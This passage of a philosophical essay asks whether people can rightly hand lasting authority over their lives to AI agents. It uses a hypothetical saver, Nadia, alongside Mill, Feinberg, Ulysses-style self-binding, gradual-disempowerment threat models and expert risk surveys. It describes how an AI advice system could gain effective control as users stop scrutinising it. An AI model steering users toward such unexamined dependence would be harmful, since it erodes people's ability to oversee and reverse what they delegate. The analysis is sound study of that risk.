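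The argument also applies to AI. The fact that Nadia keeps her savings agent is some evidence that it serves her, but only if she is able to dismiss it. But Mill thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost any agreement, except perhaps those concerning money or its equivalent. He might therefore have let Nadia lock her savings in a trust but refused to enforce a contract that gave an AI the final say over where she lives and whom she marries.

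Joel Feinberg replies in *Harm to Self* (1986) that a person's autonomy is a kind of sovereignty, like a state's right to govern its territory. It is a right to decide, including the right to decide to give it up. Anyone who preserves the man's later freedom by stopping him from selling himself is treating freedom as a good to be maximised and overriding his right to dispose of it. Feinberg still thinks courts have a reason to reject slavery contracts, because such an extreme choice is unlikely to be fully voluntary, its voluntariness would be hard to test, and a mistake would be disastrous.

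On this view, Nadia has the right to give an AI lasting authority over her life if she fully understands what she is doing. That condition would be very hard to meet, because she would be consenting to versions of the system that nobody has built yet, run by a company that might change hands. And even if Feinberg is right that she may delegate irrevocably, it doesn't follow that she would still govern her own life afterwards, let alone that she would be more autonomous.

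### The extended will

Ulysses is easier to defend, because the ropes help him do what he has decided to do. Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson develop this idea in *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2010), arguing that much successful self-control depends on things outside the head, though people often think of willpower as an inner strength. A student who can't concentrate at home might go to the library and leave her phone behind. She needs less inner strength there, but she is still the one making herself work. In *Scaffolded autonomy*, Anderson compares the extended will to the extended mind. The library supplies part of the student's self-control, much as Otto's notebook supplies part of his memory.

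The extended will helps people carry out their decisions but doesn't make decisions for them. The ropes held Ulysses to a decision he had already made, and an agent does the same for Nadia when it holds her shares through a crash because she told it to. If the agent decides she should work until sixty-five, it is following somebody else's will, even if it has good reasons.

Ulysses's arrangement has three features that keep it a form of self-government. It restrains him from only one kind of act, on one stretch of sea. It serves his own purpose of hearing the song and getting home alive. It also ends when the ship is out of earshot and the crew unties him. Mill's slave has none of these protections, since his master can order him to do almost anything, for the master's purposes, until one of them dies.

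But the way out can't be available on demand. If the crew had obeyed Ulysses when he begged, the ropes would have been useless. A person who binds herself therefore needs a way to revise the arrangement after the temptation has passed, or through someone the temptation doesn't affect. Some people with bipolar disorder sign a directive, while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse treatment then, and they can rewrite the directive when they recover. Nadia could get similar protection by setting a date on which the agent's authority expires unless she renews it.

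A wide scope is more acceptable if the other two conditions hold. A Catholic nun vows lifelong obedience, which affects nearly everything she does. But she first spends several years under temporary vows, her obedience serves an ideal she believes in, and the Church can release her. An AI company could easily copy the trial period. A real release would be harder to offer, because someone whose agent has run their affairs for twenty years may be free to cancel it but unable to manage without it.

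### Losing control without deciding to

People can lose the ability to take back delegated decisions even if they never sign anything irrevocable. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk effectively gains the power to act as its user gradually stops second-guessing it. The system's own answers affect how fast this happens. A safety test before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm, but answers can do more harm as the user becomes less cautious.

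Nadia might start by reading all her agent's recommendations, then skim them, and eventually approve them unread. She could have stopped on any day. Mill's argument doesn't apply directly, because she never made a contract that a court could refuse to enforce.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a definition we can use to tell when such a drift has become irreversible. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence and temporary delegation are not enough, but people could meet the definition while remaining numerous, prosperous and formally in charge. By the same standard, Nadia's right to cancel protects her only if she could realistically cope afterwards.

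Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could lose control in this way. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and voters can remove a government. If AI replaces people in these roles, these checks may weaken without anyone abolishing them. Losing control in one area can also weaken it in another, as when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence laws. Eventually people might be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit and colleagues, quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

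This argument can hold even if no AI seizes power and every company that replaces a department with AI, and every person who hires an AI agent, has good reasons.

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people would lose their autonomy even if AI were entirely benevolent. He expects AI to become better than people at most tasks, so deciding for oneself would lead to worse results. People would delegate more and lose the skills they stopped using, and institutions would come to resist human decisions as slow and unreliable. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, a form of court-ordered guardianship.

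A collective loss of autonomy would be worse than an individual one because there would be nobody independent left to appeal to. The singer Britney Spears got out of her conservatorship in 2021, after thirteen years, with the help of a lawyer and a judge who were not under conservatorship themselves.

However, two of Krook's assumptions conflict. He holds that no reward can make up for losing autonomy, and illustrates this with slave owners who defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy. He also holds that it will become illogical for people to make their own decisions if the results are worse. But if autonomy is worth more than any reward, people have a strong reason to keep deciding even when they decide badly. Krook's argument works better as a prediction about temptation. He thinks people are already too willing to trade liberty for convenience, and each trade may seem too small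 to matter. Such a society has the same problem as Ulysses, and might need to bind itself in advance, for example with laws that reserve certain decisions for people.

### How strong is each step?

**Competitive pressure.** A company that keeps its staff may lose business to rivals that use cheaper AI instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among AI developers, where a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost while the benefits go to society at large. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US census figures showing that the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. These figures include companies that use AI only to draft letters, so they don't measure how many have handed decisions to it.

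Governments can also limit what companies compete on. Where the law restricts lorry drivers' hours, a haulage firm can't legally undercut its rivals by making exhausted drivers work. Such rules are harder to agree on between countries, and someone has to see the need for them. Saeri and colleagues examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies and found almost no acknowledgement of the risks from competitive races or from the concentration of power, though companies may recognise risks that they don't disclose.

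**Loss of skill.** The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, describes early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. It also reports that AI can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. This supports part of Krook's argument, but he predicts a much broader decline, including in people's ability to care for one another. Studies of particular skills, such as the endoscopists' ability to find polyps, have had mixed results. People can relearn a skill if someone is left to teach it. The loss would be much harder to reverse if a whole profession stopped practising it, but that would probably take decades, and no study of AI has lasted that long.

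**Institutions that no longer need people.** Most pensioners no longer work, but in many democracies politicians are afraid to offend them. This seems to contradict the claim that people's influence depends on their labour, but pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work and taxes. Some oil-rich states are closer to not needing their people, because their rulers can fund the government without taxing citizens much and have less reason to listen to them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite its great oil wealth. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens less, and that it would be wise to strengthen them before that happens.

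**Continued progress.** *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Krook, Kulveit and colleagues, and others all assume that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled, people might keep enough important roles to retain their influence. So far, progress has sped up. Krook cites a finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and in November 2026 the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. But these figures measure ability, and laws, habits and distrust can all delay giving authority to a system that is able to use it.

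It would also be hard to tell whether the process was under way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already ceded authority. It adds that even for military AI, researchers still need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want research on how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and on where the tipping points lie. Until researchers can do this, the hypothesis will be hard to confirm or refute.

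### Can individual consent justify a collective transfer?

Suppose Nadia's bank has 10,000 customers and employs human advisers as long as at least 2,000 customers use them. One by one, 8,000 customers switch to AI agents. When one more switches, the bank closes the advice desk. To reopen it, the bank would have to hire and train new advisers, which would be worthwhile only if at least 4,000 customers used them.

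All 8,001 people who switched chose to, and any of them could have gone back until the desk closed. Now none of them can go back alone, because about 2,000 would have to change their minds at roughly the same time. The 1,999 who stayed have lost their advisers even though they delegated nothing.

Sen says in his Dewey Lectures that people can't exercise many of their liberties separately, because their lives are so interdependent. He suggests that effective power in such cases may depend on what all or nearly all members of a group would have chosen. Nearly all the bank's customers might have wanted to keep some human advisers in case the agents went wrong. If so, the customers as a group lost effective power over whether human advice remained available, even though each got the agent she chose. Their individual consent can't justify that loss, because nobody asked them about it.

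One could object that technology often removes options in this way. Mobile phones led to the disappearance of most phone boxes, and few people think this required everyone's consent. The objection is fair for the advice desk, because customers could still campaign to restore it or ask the government to protect it. It is less convincing for the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people would lose the means to campaign or make the government listen.

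A vote would be a better basis for a collective transfer than thousands of separate purchases, but it could not justify a permanent transfer. Feinberg's reply to Mill relies on a person's sovereignty over his own life. A majority has no such sovereignty over those who voted against the transfer, or over people not yet born. So Nadia's generation may not bind the next one to government by AI, even if she may bind herself for life. Her generation could reasonably delegate some public decisions for a fixed period, provided people kept the skills and institutions needed to take them back.

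### How experts rate the risk

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the survey's 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". This covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control, in ways that could leave people feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or less able to think.

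The experts did not place loss of agency among the five most severe risks, which had average scores of 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They still thought each of the 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and organisations took cost-effective precautions. Only five risks stayed above 10%, and loss of agency was not one of them, so its estimate lies between 5% and 10%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

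These figures are the panel's beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. But the scale may understate this risk, because its ten kinds of harm include harm to civil rights and democratic norms but not loss of autonomy. A society of healthy, wealthy people who no longer decided anything important could score quite low for harm if their rights and elections still formally existed. The survey also looked only five years ahead, which is a short time for a gradual process.

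One expert expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that it could not simply turn them off to diagnose a problem. Another cited gradual disempowerment as a reason to put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with precautions. That expert held users primarily responsible and wanted them to learn to delegate more carefully. A third held the developers of general-purpose AI primarily responsible, because their designs determine how much autonomy people can keep. More careful users might avoid drifting, as Nadia did, into approving recommendations without reading them, but users acting separately could not have kept the bank's advice desk open.
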